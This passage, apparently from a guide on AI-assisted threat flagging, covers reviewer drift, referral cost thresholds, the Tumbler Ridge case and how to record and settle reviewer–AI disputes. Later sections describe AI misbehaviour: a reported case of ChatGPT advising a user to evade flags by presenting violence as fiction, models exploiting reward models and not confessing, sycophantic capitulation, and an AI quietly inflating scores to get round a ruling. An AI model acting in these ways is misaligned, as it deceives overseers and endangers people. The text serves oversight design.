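Lines can also appear to converge because reviewers defer to the AI. In the running example before any adjustment, the reviewers and the AI disagree on 34% of messages if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each reviewer sees the AI's verdict first and accepts it in half the cases where she would have disagreed. Agreement then rises from 66% to 83%. Her hit rate rises to 88%, her false-alarm rate more than doubles to 21%, and her criterion falls from +0.22 to −0.17, about halfway to the AI's. A manager would think the team had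 learned to work with its AI system, although nobody had decided to lower the line.

The damage grows if the company then trains the AI on the reviewers' decisions, because many of those decisions repeat the AI's own verdicts. The company also loses its check on missed threats, since a reviewer who trusts the AI will tend to clear whatever the AI clears.

### Keeping the lines matched

The main safeguard is a fixed set of reference cases that reviewers and the AI judge again at regular intervals. Because the cases stay the same, a change in the results means that a judge has changed. In these invented results, the organisation corrects the problem after each check:

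| Check | Reviewers' c | AI system's c | Recorded change since the last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | +0.22 | +0.22 | AI's cut-off raised |
| April | −0.10 | +0.22 | None |
| July | +0.20 | −0.15 | New model version |
| October | −0.15 | −0.15 | None |

In April the reviewers have drifted and need training. In July the new model needs a new cut-off. By October the reviewers and the AI match perfectly, but both have moved well below January's line without anyone deciding that they should. An organisation that tracked only their agreement would miss this. The shift could happen if the company had trained the AI on recent decisions by reviewers who were drifting.

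The size of the set depends on the smallest change worth catching. Sunkavalli found that re-marking the same 20 essays would detect each of the four larger version changes at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point change took about 100. A yes or no carries less information than a mark out of 1,000, so a check on flags needs more cases. If the AI gives scores, comparing those directly is better. An organisation should run the check before it switches to a new model version and on a schedule, in case a provider changes a model without announcing it.

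People remember cases, unlike language models without access to past sessions, so the organisation can use a different part of the reference set each time and change names and places. It can also mix the cases into the ordinary queue so that reviewers don't know when it is measuring them. Adding a few at a time is best, because a large batch would change the share of threats in the queue.

To keep reviewers from deferring to the AI, the organisation should have them record their own judgment before they see the AI's, and should keep both that judgment and any later revision. Comparing the two shows how often reviewers change their minds and whether for good reasons. The queue should mix flagged messages with cleared ones, so that a message's presence doesn't reveal the AI's verdict. Reviewing this way is slower, so an organisation with many messages to review might do it for a random tenth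 of them and use those to assess the reviewers.

The organisation needs a dated record of every deliberate change to the definition, the cut-off, the prompt, the model version or the panel. Each entry should give the reason, who approved the change, and each side's criterion before and after. Without this record, nobody can tell months later whether a lower threshold is a mistake or a policy. When the policy owner changes the definition, some reference cases will need new rulings. The organisation should keep the old rulings too, so that it can still measure whether a judge's threshold has shifted for any other reason.

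## Deciding when a flag should lead to action

Even when reviewers and an AI system agree that a message is a credible threat, somebody has to decide whether to call the police. That decision depends on how likely the writer is to hurt anyone and on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a flagged user will attack someone. A false alarm, here a police visit to a harmless person, costs C_FP. A miss, here an attack that the police could have stopped, costs C_FN. If the organisation calls the police, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, since the call is a mistake only if the user is harmless. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_FN. Calling is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

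p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Among users at that threshold, the police would visit 50 harmless people for every attacker.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a threshold the relative weight an organisation gives to misses and false alarms. An organisation that calls the police only when an attack is more likely than not is treating a false alarm as just as bad as a miss, though probably nobody there believes that. The radiologists in Chan and colleagues' study treated a miss as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, which implies a threshold of about 13%.

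This version of the rule assumes that a call always prevents the attack. If a call prevents it only a fraction e of the time, the threshold becomes C_FP / (C_FP + e × C_FN). If e is one in five, the threshold rises from 2% to 9%. The rule also assumes that both costs can be measured on the same scale and are the same in every case, although a police visit may be much worse for a frightened teenager than for a novelist.

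The hardest assumption to meet is that somebody knows p. A score calibrated to a panel's rulings doesn't measure p, because the whole panel might call a message a threat even if fewer than one in a hundred people who write such messages would attack anyone. Small probabilities are also hard to check. To confirm that a group of users has an attack rate of 2%, give or take one percentage point, an organisation would have to follow about 750 of them without reporting any.

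Suppose an investigator and a lawyer agree that a message is a credible threat and that its writer has a 5% chance of attacking someone. The investigator thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold is 2% and she wants to call the police. The lawyer thinks it is 10 times as bad, so his threshold is 9% and he doesn't. A better definition of "threat" won't help them, because they already agree that the message is one. If they disagreed about how often police visits prevent attacks, they could look for evidence, but someone with authority has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Each of them should therefore write down the probability of an attack, how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm, and an estimate of e, so that whoever decides can see which one they disagree about.

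### When true cases are rare

Suppose 100 of a million conversations come from people who will attack someone, and an AI system flags 95% of these and 1% of the rest. The system distinguishes the two groups much better than either judge in the running example. But it flags 95 conversations from attackers and 9,999 from harmless people, so under 1% of its flags are correct.

A reviewer then reads every flagged conversation. She upholds 80% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's. This invented table counts a false alarm as 1 and assumes that every call to the police about an attacker prevents the attack:

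| Policy | Calls to police | False alarms | Attacks missed | Total cost if a miss costs 50 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | 0 | 0 | 100 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Call about every flag | 10,094 | 9,999 | 5 | 10,249 | 10,049 |
| Call about flags the reviewer upholds | 1,076 | 1,000 | 24 | 2,200 | 1,240 |

Calling the police about every flag is the worst policy by both the investigator's and the lawyer's standards, even though the AI catches 95% of attackers. The reviewer raises the share of correct calls to 7%, which is above the investigator's threshold of 2% but below the lawyer's of 9%. The investigator therefore prefers the third policy, and the lawyer would rather never call.

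Fewer false alarms would help more than a higher hit rate. If the AI caught all 100 attackers but kept flagging 1% of everyone else, still only 1% of its flags would be correct. Halving its false-alarm rate would raise that to about 2%.

### Act, review or leave

Most organisations set a range for human review between ignoring a flag and acting on it. A review is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. Suppose a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and a review is a twentieth as bad as one. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, review is the best choice when the probability p that the flag is correct is between 0.1% and 95%. Outside that range, the review is a greater burden than the risk of a mistake, so it is better to ignore flags below 0.1% and act on those above 95% without review.

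The reviewer in the table makes mistakes, and allowing for them narrows the zone to between 0.4% and 7.8%. Above 7.8%, calling the police without asking her works out better in this calculation, because she would wrongly clear one attacker in five. Few organisations would do that, and the AI's estimate of 8% could easily be wrong too. A better response is to prevent any reviewer from closing a high-scoring case alone.

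At OpenAI, staff use structured criteria to assess cases that reviewers escalate for closer investigation. The company is automating some milder steps. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. Wrongly ending a chat does little harm, so the threshold for ending one can be low.

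The number of reviewers often determines where the middle zone starts. Suppose the million conversations arrive over a month, and a reviewer who spends five minutes on each can read 1,920 in that time. Reading all 10,094 flagged conversations would take five or six reviewers. A company with only one reviewer has to raise the AI's cut-off until only 1,920 conversations are flagged. If the evidence follows the bell curves of signal detection theory, the AI's hit rate then falls from 95% to about 86%, and the reviewer never sees the conversations of nine more attackers.

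That company's staff budget has set its threshold, perhaps without anyone noticing. The policy owner should record a cut in reviewers as a change to the threshold, and compare the cost of hiring with the harm that could result from leaving cases unread.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected an account whose user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't refer it, because the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

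OpenAI's staff had disagreed about whether to alert the Canadian police. About a dozen employees discussed it before management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Victims and their families make a stronger claim in their lawsuits, alleging that the company's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), as Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. Complaints filed in September 2026 also allege that the public relations team overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of that team was involved in the decision or that public relations played any part.

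On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that 27 people were injured. After the attack, OpenAI discovered that the user had opened a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed. Global News also cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had advised the user to avoid flags by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. If that is right, the user was exploiting the exclusion for fiction found in most definitions of a threat, including the draft above.

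*ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that OpenAI's standard for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company justified its decision not to alert police by the absence of planning, but a user can be dangerous without telling a chatbot the plan. The attack also came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had foreseen it could have said that it wasn't imminent. Imminence is a sensible test for sending a patrol car immediately, but an earlier warning gives the police more time to act. The Logic reports that Sean Fraser, Canada's justice minister, also saw problems with how the company applied its standard, in its assessment of both credibility and imminence.

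O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February 2026, describes more flexible criteria. They can cover a user who poses a risk of imminent violence without discussing a target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. OpenAI would refer the account if it discovered it today. The company also promised Canada a direct contact for its police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April, as Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) reported.

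The letter dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago", which suggests that the criteria changed before the attack. Global News asked OpenAI when the changes took effect and got no answer. If they took effect before the attack, it would have made sense to re-examine recent bans that had fallen just short of the old standard. Any organisation that lowers an action threshold should do this, because people it decided not to report last month may meet the new standard.

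OpenAI says it now refers far more users to law enforcement. Mint, also summarising the Wall Street Journal, gives the earlier rate as roughly 15 to 30 referrals a year. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), the company claims more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that pace, the yearly total would be at least 27 times the earlier rate. A lower threshold could explain the rise, but so could better detection or more users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that outsiders can't verify the claim, and that OpenAI published no earlier quarterly count to compare it with. The company has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even at the new rate OpenAI refers about one in a million per quarter, or fewer.

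### Privacy, over-reporting and hindsight

After an attack, the case for a high threshold looks weaker than it is. Mint reports that OpenAI staff met in the summer of 2025 to discuss about ten cases and decide what should lead to a referral. The investigators wanted to notify the police far more often. The legal team wanted more privacy for users, and the company worried that police arriving unannounced would distress a young person and their family. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public* describes the conflict as between public safety and people's privacy from corporate and government surveillance.

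False alarms also do harm that doesn't appear in any single case. If people expect a chatbot to report them, some will stop mentioning violent thoughts to it, and the company will lose the chance to direct them to help. A thousand weak referrals could also make the 76 that matter harder to find. Public pressure will mostly lower the threshold for reporting, because the news covers missed attacks but seldom covers mistaken police visits to a family.

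One way to ease the conflict is to use steps that do less damage when they are wrong. Constantin reports that since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. For many teenagers, an unnecessary alert is probably less harmful than a police visit, so by the cost rule, alerts can rest on weaker evidence as long as parents can do something about the danger.

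The lawsuits raise the question of how much a referral would have achieved. British Columbia's government claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Under the cost rule, this amounts to claiming that e was high. OpenAI told the court that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school (Infobae, 2026, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*). Even if that is true, a call might still have worked, because police who visited the home might have found other evidence. OpenAI also argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police. A court could agree with that without deciding where a sensible threshold lies.

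An attack by an unreported user isn't enough to determine where the reporting threshold should have been. Suppose a company declines to report 100 users who each have an independent 2% chance of attacking someone. There is an 87% chance that at least one will attack someone, even if the company estimated every risk correctly and the threshold was reasonable.

Other cases would support different conclusions if each were judged by its outcome. Mint describes a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting people at his school and uploaded a photo of himself with a gun and a map of the building. OpenAI didn't report him, and the employees in the Journal's report know of no violence since. The lack of known violence doesn't make the decision right, given how much evidence there was. In Florida, OpenAI told the FBI about a man who had written that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of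 the month. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). His lawyer said that he owned no guns, and nobody can know whether he would have tried to kill her.

A fairer test is to take every case with similar evidence, including those that ended without harm, and have people who don't know the outcomes decide which they would have referred. Some flaws in a rule can also be seen without knowing any outcomes. For example, a standard that depends on users describing their plans will miss those who don't mention them. OpenAI could have recognised this before February 2026 and, by its own account, may have done so.

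### Putting numbers on threshold language

The phrase "imminent and credible risk" leaves open how large the risk has to be. AI companies' thresholds for dangerous capabilities have a similar problem. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's lists capabilities, such as automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to make such thresholds comparable by translating them into expected harm per year.

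For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = N × P × h

The yearly harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The harm that an AI model adds is the yearly harm with the model minus the yearly harm without it. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $100,000. The yearly harm is then $20 million. If a model raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the yearly harm becomes $45 million, so the model adds $25 million. This added harm is then multiplied by a factor that depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 for public access through a company's servers, lower if only vetted users have access, and possibly above 1 if anyone can download the model.

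Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They set the limit on added harm at $1 billion, a figure from a Californian law. To stay under it, a company with a highly capable model would have to cut users' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access allows. This implies public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year.

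That number is much less certain than it looks. Anterola and colleagues chose the attack volumes, success rates and access multipliers themselves, and describe them as illustrative. They hold the harm per successful attack constant and ignore correlations between an attack's stages. The Californian figure applies to a single incident, whereas theirs is a yearly total. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number. Their formula has no term for what legitimate users lose when a company restricts a model. The cost rule counts that loss as the cost of a false alarm, and without it the decision to restrict a model depends entirely on the $1 billion limit.

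Their lowest proposed threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network at a rate distinguishable from zero. In the tests they cite, GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But they chose the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero after even one success (about 0.25% for one success in ten attempts), so one lucky run would still be enough. Requiring two or three completions would come closer to what they intended.

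The same approach could make a referral standard clearer. A company might replace "imminent and credible risk" with "at least a 2% chance of a serious attack within six months". Reviewers' estimates would be rough, but the investigators and lawyers could say whether they disagreed about the 2% threshold, the six-month window or the risk posed by the particular user.

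## Reporting and settling disagreements

The investigator and the lawyer who disagreed about calling the police could make progress once each wrote down a probability and how bad the consequences would be. A reviewer and an AI system that disagree about whether a message is a threat need a similar record. A policy owner can't settle their disagreement if she hears only that the AI flagged the message and the reviewer cleared it.

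### What to record

Suppose a user types this to a chatbot: "Whoever is on the front desk at Mill Road on Monday gets a broken jaw. I've still got my pass." The AI flags it as a credible threat of violence. The reviewer clears it, because the draft definition requires a real person or group that the writer could find, and she finds no identifiable target. An invented record of their disagreement might look like this:

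| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Case | The message and its conversation; the AI read all of it, the reviewer only the last ten messages |
| Definition | Credible threat of violence, version 1.3 |
| AI system's verdict | Threat, score 78 |
| Reviewer's verdict | Not a threat, score 35 |
| Distance from the line | AI: 14 points above its cut-off of 64. Reviewer: 15 points below her usual line of 50 |
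| Element in dispute | (a), a real person or group that the writer could find |
| Reasons | AI: he could find whoever is on the desk. Reviewer: a job isn't a person, and he doesn't know who will be there |
| Likely source | Wording, possibly facts |
| What would change the verdict | AI: signs that this is fiction. Reviewer: a name, or a ruling that a job at a known place counts |

Each side should complete its entries before seeing the other's, since reviewers tend to adopt an AI's verdict.

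The distances give an early clue to what is wrong. If both scores were within a point or two of the line, either verdict might change on another day. The scores are 14 and 15 points from the line, so a change is less likely. The calibration curve fitted earlier predicts that about 85% of the reference panel would flag a message with a score of 78. But if the panel has never ruled on a threat to an unnamed person, that prediction is based entirely on other kinds of threat.

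Naming the element in dispute makes both sides go through the definition. Here they agree that a broken jaw is physical harm and that the day, the place and the pass are concrete signs, so the policy owner can ignore (b) and (c). The last entry is the most useful because the overseer can test it by giving each side what it asked for and checking whether its verdict changes.

### Matching the remedy to the source

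| Source | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Have both sides judge the message again without their earlier answers | Repeat judgments |
| Facts | Give both sides the same information | The missing context |
| Wording | Get each side's verdict under the other's reading | A ruling by the policy owner |
| Values | Check whether the verdicts still differ when both sides use the same facts and reading | A decision by someone with authority over the trade-off |

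Testing for noise first makes sense because repeating a judgment takes little effort and noise can produce many disputes. If the AI and the reviewer would each flag a certain message 70% of the time, they have the same view of it, yet their verdicts will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Taking the majority of five judgments from each side reduces this only to 27%. Comparing how often each side flags the message works better. An AI can judge the same message repeatedly in separate sessions. A reviewer will remember it, so her colleagues may have to stand in for her, although their verdicts also reflect differences between people.

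In the Mill Road case, the AI flags the message in all ten sessions, and two other reviewers clear it. The disagreement is therefore unlikely to be noise.

Next, the reviewer reads the whole conversation. The writer used to clean a council office on Mill Road, and the council has just rejected his housing appeal. The office is real, and he probably does have a pass. She raises her score from 35 to 42 but still clears the message.

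The overseer then asks herself what she would decide if a job at a known place counted as a target, and concludes that she would flag the message. She also runs the AI with a definition that accepts only particular people as targets, since this is more reliable than asking it what it would do, and it clears the message. Each side reaches the other's verdict when it uses the other's definition, so the dispute is about wording.

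If the reviewer had said she still wouldn't flag a man who had just lost his housing appeal, the dispute would have been about values. Someone would have had to weigh the desk worker's safety against the harm of treating an angry man as dangerous, and record the result as a choice.

### From a ruling to a new definition

The policy owner rules that the message is a threat and drafts a boundary note: "An unnamed person meets (a) if the writer says where and when to find them."

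Before adopting the note, she tests it on 60 past cases without a named target. Nine that reviewers had cleared would now count as threats. She is happy with eight of them, but the ninth reads "Whoever took my yoghurt from the third-floor fridge dies at noon." It meets every element because it gives a place and a time and mentions killing. She adds an exclusion for obvious exaggeration, knowing that reviewers will sometimes disagree about what is obvious.

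Both changes go into version 1.4. The organisation adds the Mill Road case to its precedents, updates the AI's instructions and measures both sides' criteria again. It also writes a new case of the same kind for the reference set, because the AI may now see the original in its instructions. The reviewer's verdict was a reasonable reading of version 1.3 and shouldn't count as an error. If it does, she and her colleagues will learn to avoid disputes by agreeing with the AI.

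All this could take a week, and the writer mentioned Monday. Whether to warn the office depends on the action threshold. Whoever is responsible for that decision should make it immediately, without waiting for a ruling on what "person" means.

### What similar reasons and opposite verdicts can show

An organisation with thousands of disputes can't investigate each one like this. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tested whether AI systems' reasons could help pick the cases that most need a person. They gave five copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Nano different prompts, which emphasised context, community norms, free expression, the law or harm prevention. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification. The researchers converted the justifications into embeddings and calculated their average similarity. They counted the verdicts as the same if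 at least four of the five copies agreed.

The 1,000 comments came from the hate speech collection that Sachdeva and Boudol also used, which preserves each person's ratings. The researchers could therefore compare four patterns of reasons and verdicts with how much people had disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Reasons | Verdicts | Comments | Average disagreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
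| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |

The aim was to find the quarter of comments that people disagreed about most. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen contested comment above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5. The method based on the four patterns scored 0.72, compared with 0.66 for vote entropy, which measures only how evenly the five verdicts split. A supervised model trained on 200 comments with human ratings scored 0.73. Wawer and Chudziak point out that their method needs no such training, though they used human ratings of another 200 comments to set its similarity threshold.

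Results were similar with two other models. When all five copies received the same prompt, the method no longer outperformed measuring how much the justifications differed, so its benefit depends on giving the copies different perspectives.

It is less clear that reasons add much once we know the verdicts split. People disagreed only slightly more about split comments with similar reasons (0.81) than about those with different reasons (0.73). *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans* (Wawer and Chudziak) reports a gap of 0.05 in an earlier study of 600 comments, but it wasn't statistically significant.

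The method must also miss many contested comments. The copies disagreed on 762 of the 1,000 comments, but only about 250 counted as contested. Sending all 762 to reviewers would give an F1 score of at most 0.49, and the method scored 0.59, so it must send fewer. If it sent only the 127 with similar reasons, about 111 of them would be contested, and reviewers would not see the other 139 or so. In the earlier study, a simpler method based only on how much the justifications differed found 92% of contested comments. Wawer and Chudziak recommend that simpler method where missing a contested case is worse than an unnecessary review, which is usually true of threats.

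Wawer and Chudziak's explanation of the pattern is the most doubtful part. They call similar reasons accompanied by different verdicts the signature of "irreducible value pluralism", a conflict of values that a better model couldn't resolve. But they also caution that their method can't determine why people or models disagree, and that a model's justification may be made up after the verdict.

Their own example supports the caution. In it, the copies that prioritised harm and community norms favoured removing the comment "These people have completely lost touch with reality and are destroying everything we built," while those that prioritised free expression and the law favoured keeping it. Finding out who "these people" are might settle the matter, even though it looks like a conflict of values. The prompts also set these priorities, so the copies would have differed in this way whatever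 made people disagree.

Embedding similarity is also a poor test of whether two judges reason alike, because it largely reflects a text's topic. "The writer could find this person" and "the writer could not find this person" would probably count as similar reasons. The Mill Road dispute, which was about wording, could therefore look like a conflict of values. An organisation can use the pattern to choose cases for review, but it should use the tests above to find the source of each disagreement.

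### Letting an AI decide only when people would agree

An organisation could instead have the AI decide only the cases in which people would probably agree with it. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to do this with a statistical guarantee. They studied models that choose the better of two texts, such as two summaries of the same post. The method works like this:

1. The model estimates how likely people are to agree with its choice. Models overestimated this when asked directly, so the researchers had the model imitate several annotators, typically five. In one version, each imitation starts from a few examples of one real person's choices. The model's confidence is the average probability that the imitations give to its choice.
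2. People judge a calibration set, which had 500 cases in the main experiments.
3. Starting from a very high confidence threshold, the researchers lower it step by step. At each step they calculate an upper limit on how often the model disagrees with people above that threshold. They stop before the limit exceeds the rate they are willing to accept.
4. The model decides new cases above the threshold and passes the rest to a stronger model, which has its own threshold. If no model is confident enough, the case stays undecided.

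If α is the acceptable rate of disagreement and λ the threshold, the guarantee is

P(model agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

This holds with probability 1 − δ, where δ allows for an unlucky calibration set. Suppose α and δ are both 10%, and 200 calibration cases are above a threshold. The model may then disagree with people on at most 14 of them, or 7%, which is lower than 10% to leave a margin for luck.

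On one collection of chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every case. A sequence of three models reached a target of 85% agreement in 91% of 1,000 trials and decided 63% of the cases. The undecided cases also tended to be harder for people, with an average of 82% of annotators siding with the majority, compared with 90% on the decided cases.

For threats, the guarantee leaves important gaps. Someone still has to judge the undecided cases, which made up over a third of that collection. The guarantee applies to the average over all decided cases, so an overseer can't use it to determine whether the AI is right about a particular message. It also covers only agreement with the majority, so a company could meet it even if the AI overruled every reviewer who had personally received threats.

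A bigger problem is that threats are rare. Suppose a panel would call 100 of 10,000 messages threats. The AI confidently clears 9,500 messages, including 60 of the threats, and leaves the other 500 undecided. It agrees with the panel on more than 99% of the messages it decided. It therefore satisfies even a strict guarantee of agreement, despite clearing most of the threats. An organisation should set a separate target for the share of threats the AI wrongly clears, and test the AI against it on messages the panel considers threats.

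The proof also depends on future cases resembling the calibration set. Jung and colleagues found that the method still worked when the texts came from models that weren't in the calibration set. But the cases could change much more if users learn to present threats as fiction.

### What an AI reports about its own verdicts

The disagreement record depends on the AI accurately reporting what it did and why. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to report accurately what they did. After answering, the model is told to write a "confession", a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any ambiguities or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model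 that cheated on a task is therefore rewarded for admitting it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to make it misbehave. On average, the probability that it broke an instruction and then didn't confess was 4.4%. OpenAI's definition seems to make this a share of all the tests, so the share of violations it didn't confess must be higher. If the model broke its instructions in 40% of the tests, for example, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations.

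In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a reward model that was easy to fool. The trained model's answers got worse as it learned to exploit the reward model, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one.

This method may be hardest to use on borderline harms. Almost all the missing confessions came from cases where the instructions were ambiguous, as they are in a specification gap, or where the model didn't recognise its mistake. An AI that reads "person" as including whoever is on the desk could honestly report that it followed the definition. Its list of ambiguities might mention the problem, but the 4.4% figure measures only whether the model admitted breaking instructions. An organisation could check the lists by counting how many disputes with reviewers involved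 an ambiguity the AI had already listed.

An AI can also agree just to please its overseer, which ends the dispute without settling it. OpenAI notes that models can become too agreeable when training puts too much weight on what users prefer. To test for this, an overseer can object to the AI's correct verdicts on messages with agreed rulings, giving no reason in half the cases and a relevant new fact in the other half. If the AI gives way 45% of the time without a reason and 50% of the time with the new fact, it is responding mostly to the objection itself. For this reason too, the record should keep the AI's original verdict after it changes its answer.

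The opposite failure is to report doubt about everything. An AI that calls every message borderline will never fail to report a dispute, but reviewers will soon ignore it. OpenAI rewards confessions partly for how fully they cover uncertainties, which might encourage a model to list too many. Adding some obviously harmless messages, such as recipes, will reveal whether an AI reports too much doubt. A daily limit on how many messages the AI can refer to reviewers also helps, because it makes the AI rank its doubts.

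The AI's stated reason can also be wrong when its verdict is right. Suppose the AI writes that it flagged the Mill Road message because the man still has a pass. The overseer deletes the sentence about the pass, and the score falls only from 78 to 76. When she restores it and changes "a broken jaw" to "a formal complaint", the score falls to 12. The pass had little effect on the verdict. A policy owner who relied on the stated reason might rewrite the clause about concrete signs, although the AI would have flagged the message without such a sign. Confessions don't solve this, because they cover whether a model followed its instructions. OpenAI suggests that monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can reveal more about how it reached an answer.

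Reviewers also give reasons that had little influence on their judgments. The overseer can test for this by giving similar reviewers different versions of a message.

### When an AI disagrees with a ruling

An AI system may keep reaching a verdict that its overseer has rejected. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, allows a model to express strong disagreement through legitimate channels. Like a conscientious objector, the model can refuse to take part in something abhorrent. But it must not lie, sabotage its work, secretly hold back effort or use illegitimate means to prevent people from stopping it. When Anthropic, the businesses that use Claude and their users disagree about safety, Anthropic makes the final decision through its official processes.

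Under these rules, an AI that disagreed with a ruling about Mill Road could say so, but it couldn't quietly raise its scores for similar messages to get them over the cut-off.

Anthropic's reasons for caution apply well to flagging. Claude often has little context, can't always verify what it reads, and may be the target of someone trying to deceive it. An AI can also repeat a mistake across many conversations, so if it misreads a clause, the error affects every queue, not just one as with a human reviewer. But it will apply a mistaken ruling just as widely, so it is more important for the policy owner to hear objections.

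Anthropic promises in Claude's constitution to try to develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement with the company, but this doesn't give other organisations a procedure to copy. thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage in which Anthropic says that Claude needn't give its reasons for declining a task, as long as it is open about not helping. That may suit a conversation with a user, but a policy owner can't rule on an objection without knowing the reason for it. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it, so an organisation shouldn't assume that a guard model follows the same rules.

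OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command for how models should prioritise and reconcile instructions. This can determine whose definition of a threat the AI applies. An organisation that also wants to know what the AI would have flagged under a different reading has to ask for that separately. Developers also revise these documents, as when OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced new principles for users under 18. If an AI cites its developer's rules in a dispute, the record should include the version of those rules as well as the version of the definition.

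### Who decides, and how appeals work

A team leader can settle disputes that come from noise or missing facts, and the policy owner should settle disputes about wording. Disputes about values should go to a person or committee that the organisation names in advance and holds responsible for both missed attacks and wrongly reported users. Someone who answers only for missed attacks will want to report too many users, or too few if they answer only for complaints. The organisation should record who made each decision, when, and on what grounds. Such a record would make the disputed claims in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits much easier to check.

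Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear an appeal, and should judge the case before seeing the earlier verdicts. If the appeal shows that the original reviewer lacked a fact, only that case needs to change. If it shows that she misapplied the definition, the organisation should look for the same mistake in similar cases. An appeal against the definition itself goes to the policy owner.

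People also need to know the rule before they can challenge a decision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues more generally that people need to understand how AI treats them to be able to question it. For flags, this means telling a banned user which category and element the decision is based on, unless that would endanger someone.

An appeal system can change where reviewers draw the line, because the people who appeal are mostly those whose messages were flagged. Suppose an organisation rules on whether 100 disputed messages are threats, flagging 50 and clearing 50, and makes ten mistakes in each group. The ten users it wrongly flagged all appeal and win, but nobody appeals the ten wrong clearances. If the results become precedents, reviewers will have ten new examples of messages that aren't threats and no new examples of messages that are. They will probably start to flag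 less, even though the original mistakes were balanced. To prevent this, the organisation can send a random sample of cleared disputes to the same people who hear appeals. It can also let recipients appeal against a decision to clear a message.

### Recording a standing dissent

Some disagreements will remain after a ruling and an appeal. Suppose the policy owner had instead ruled that a job isn't a target. The AI must then clear similar messages, but it can record its view in a separate field: "Cleared under the ruling on (a). Would otherwise flag, score 78." The ruling determines what happens to the user. The dissent must not affect the score or trigger any action, because the AI could then get around any ruling by dissenting from it.

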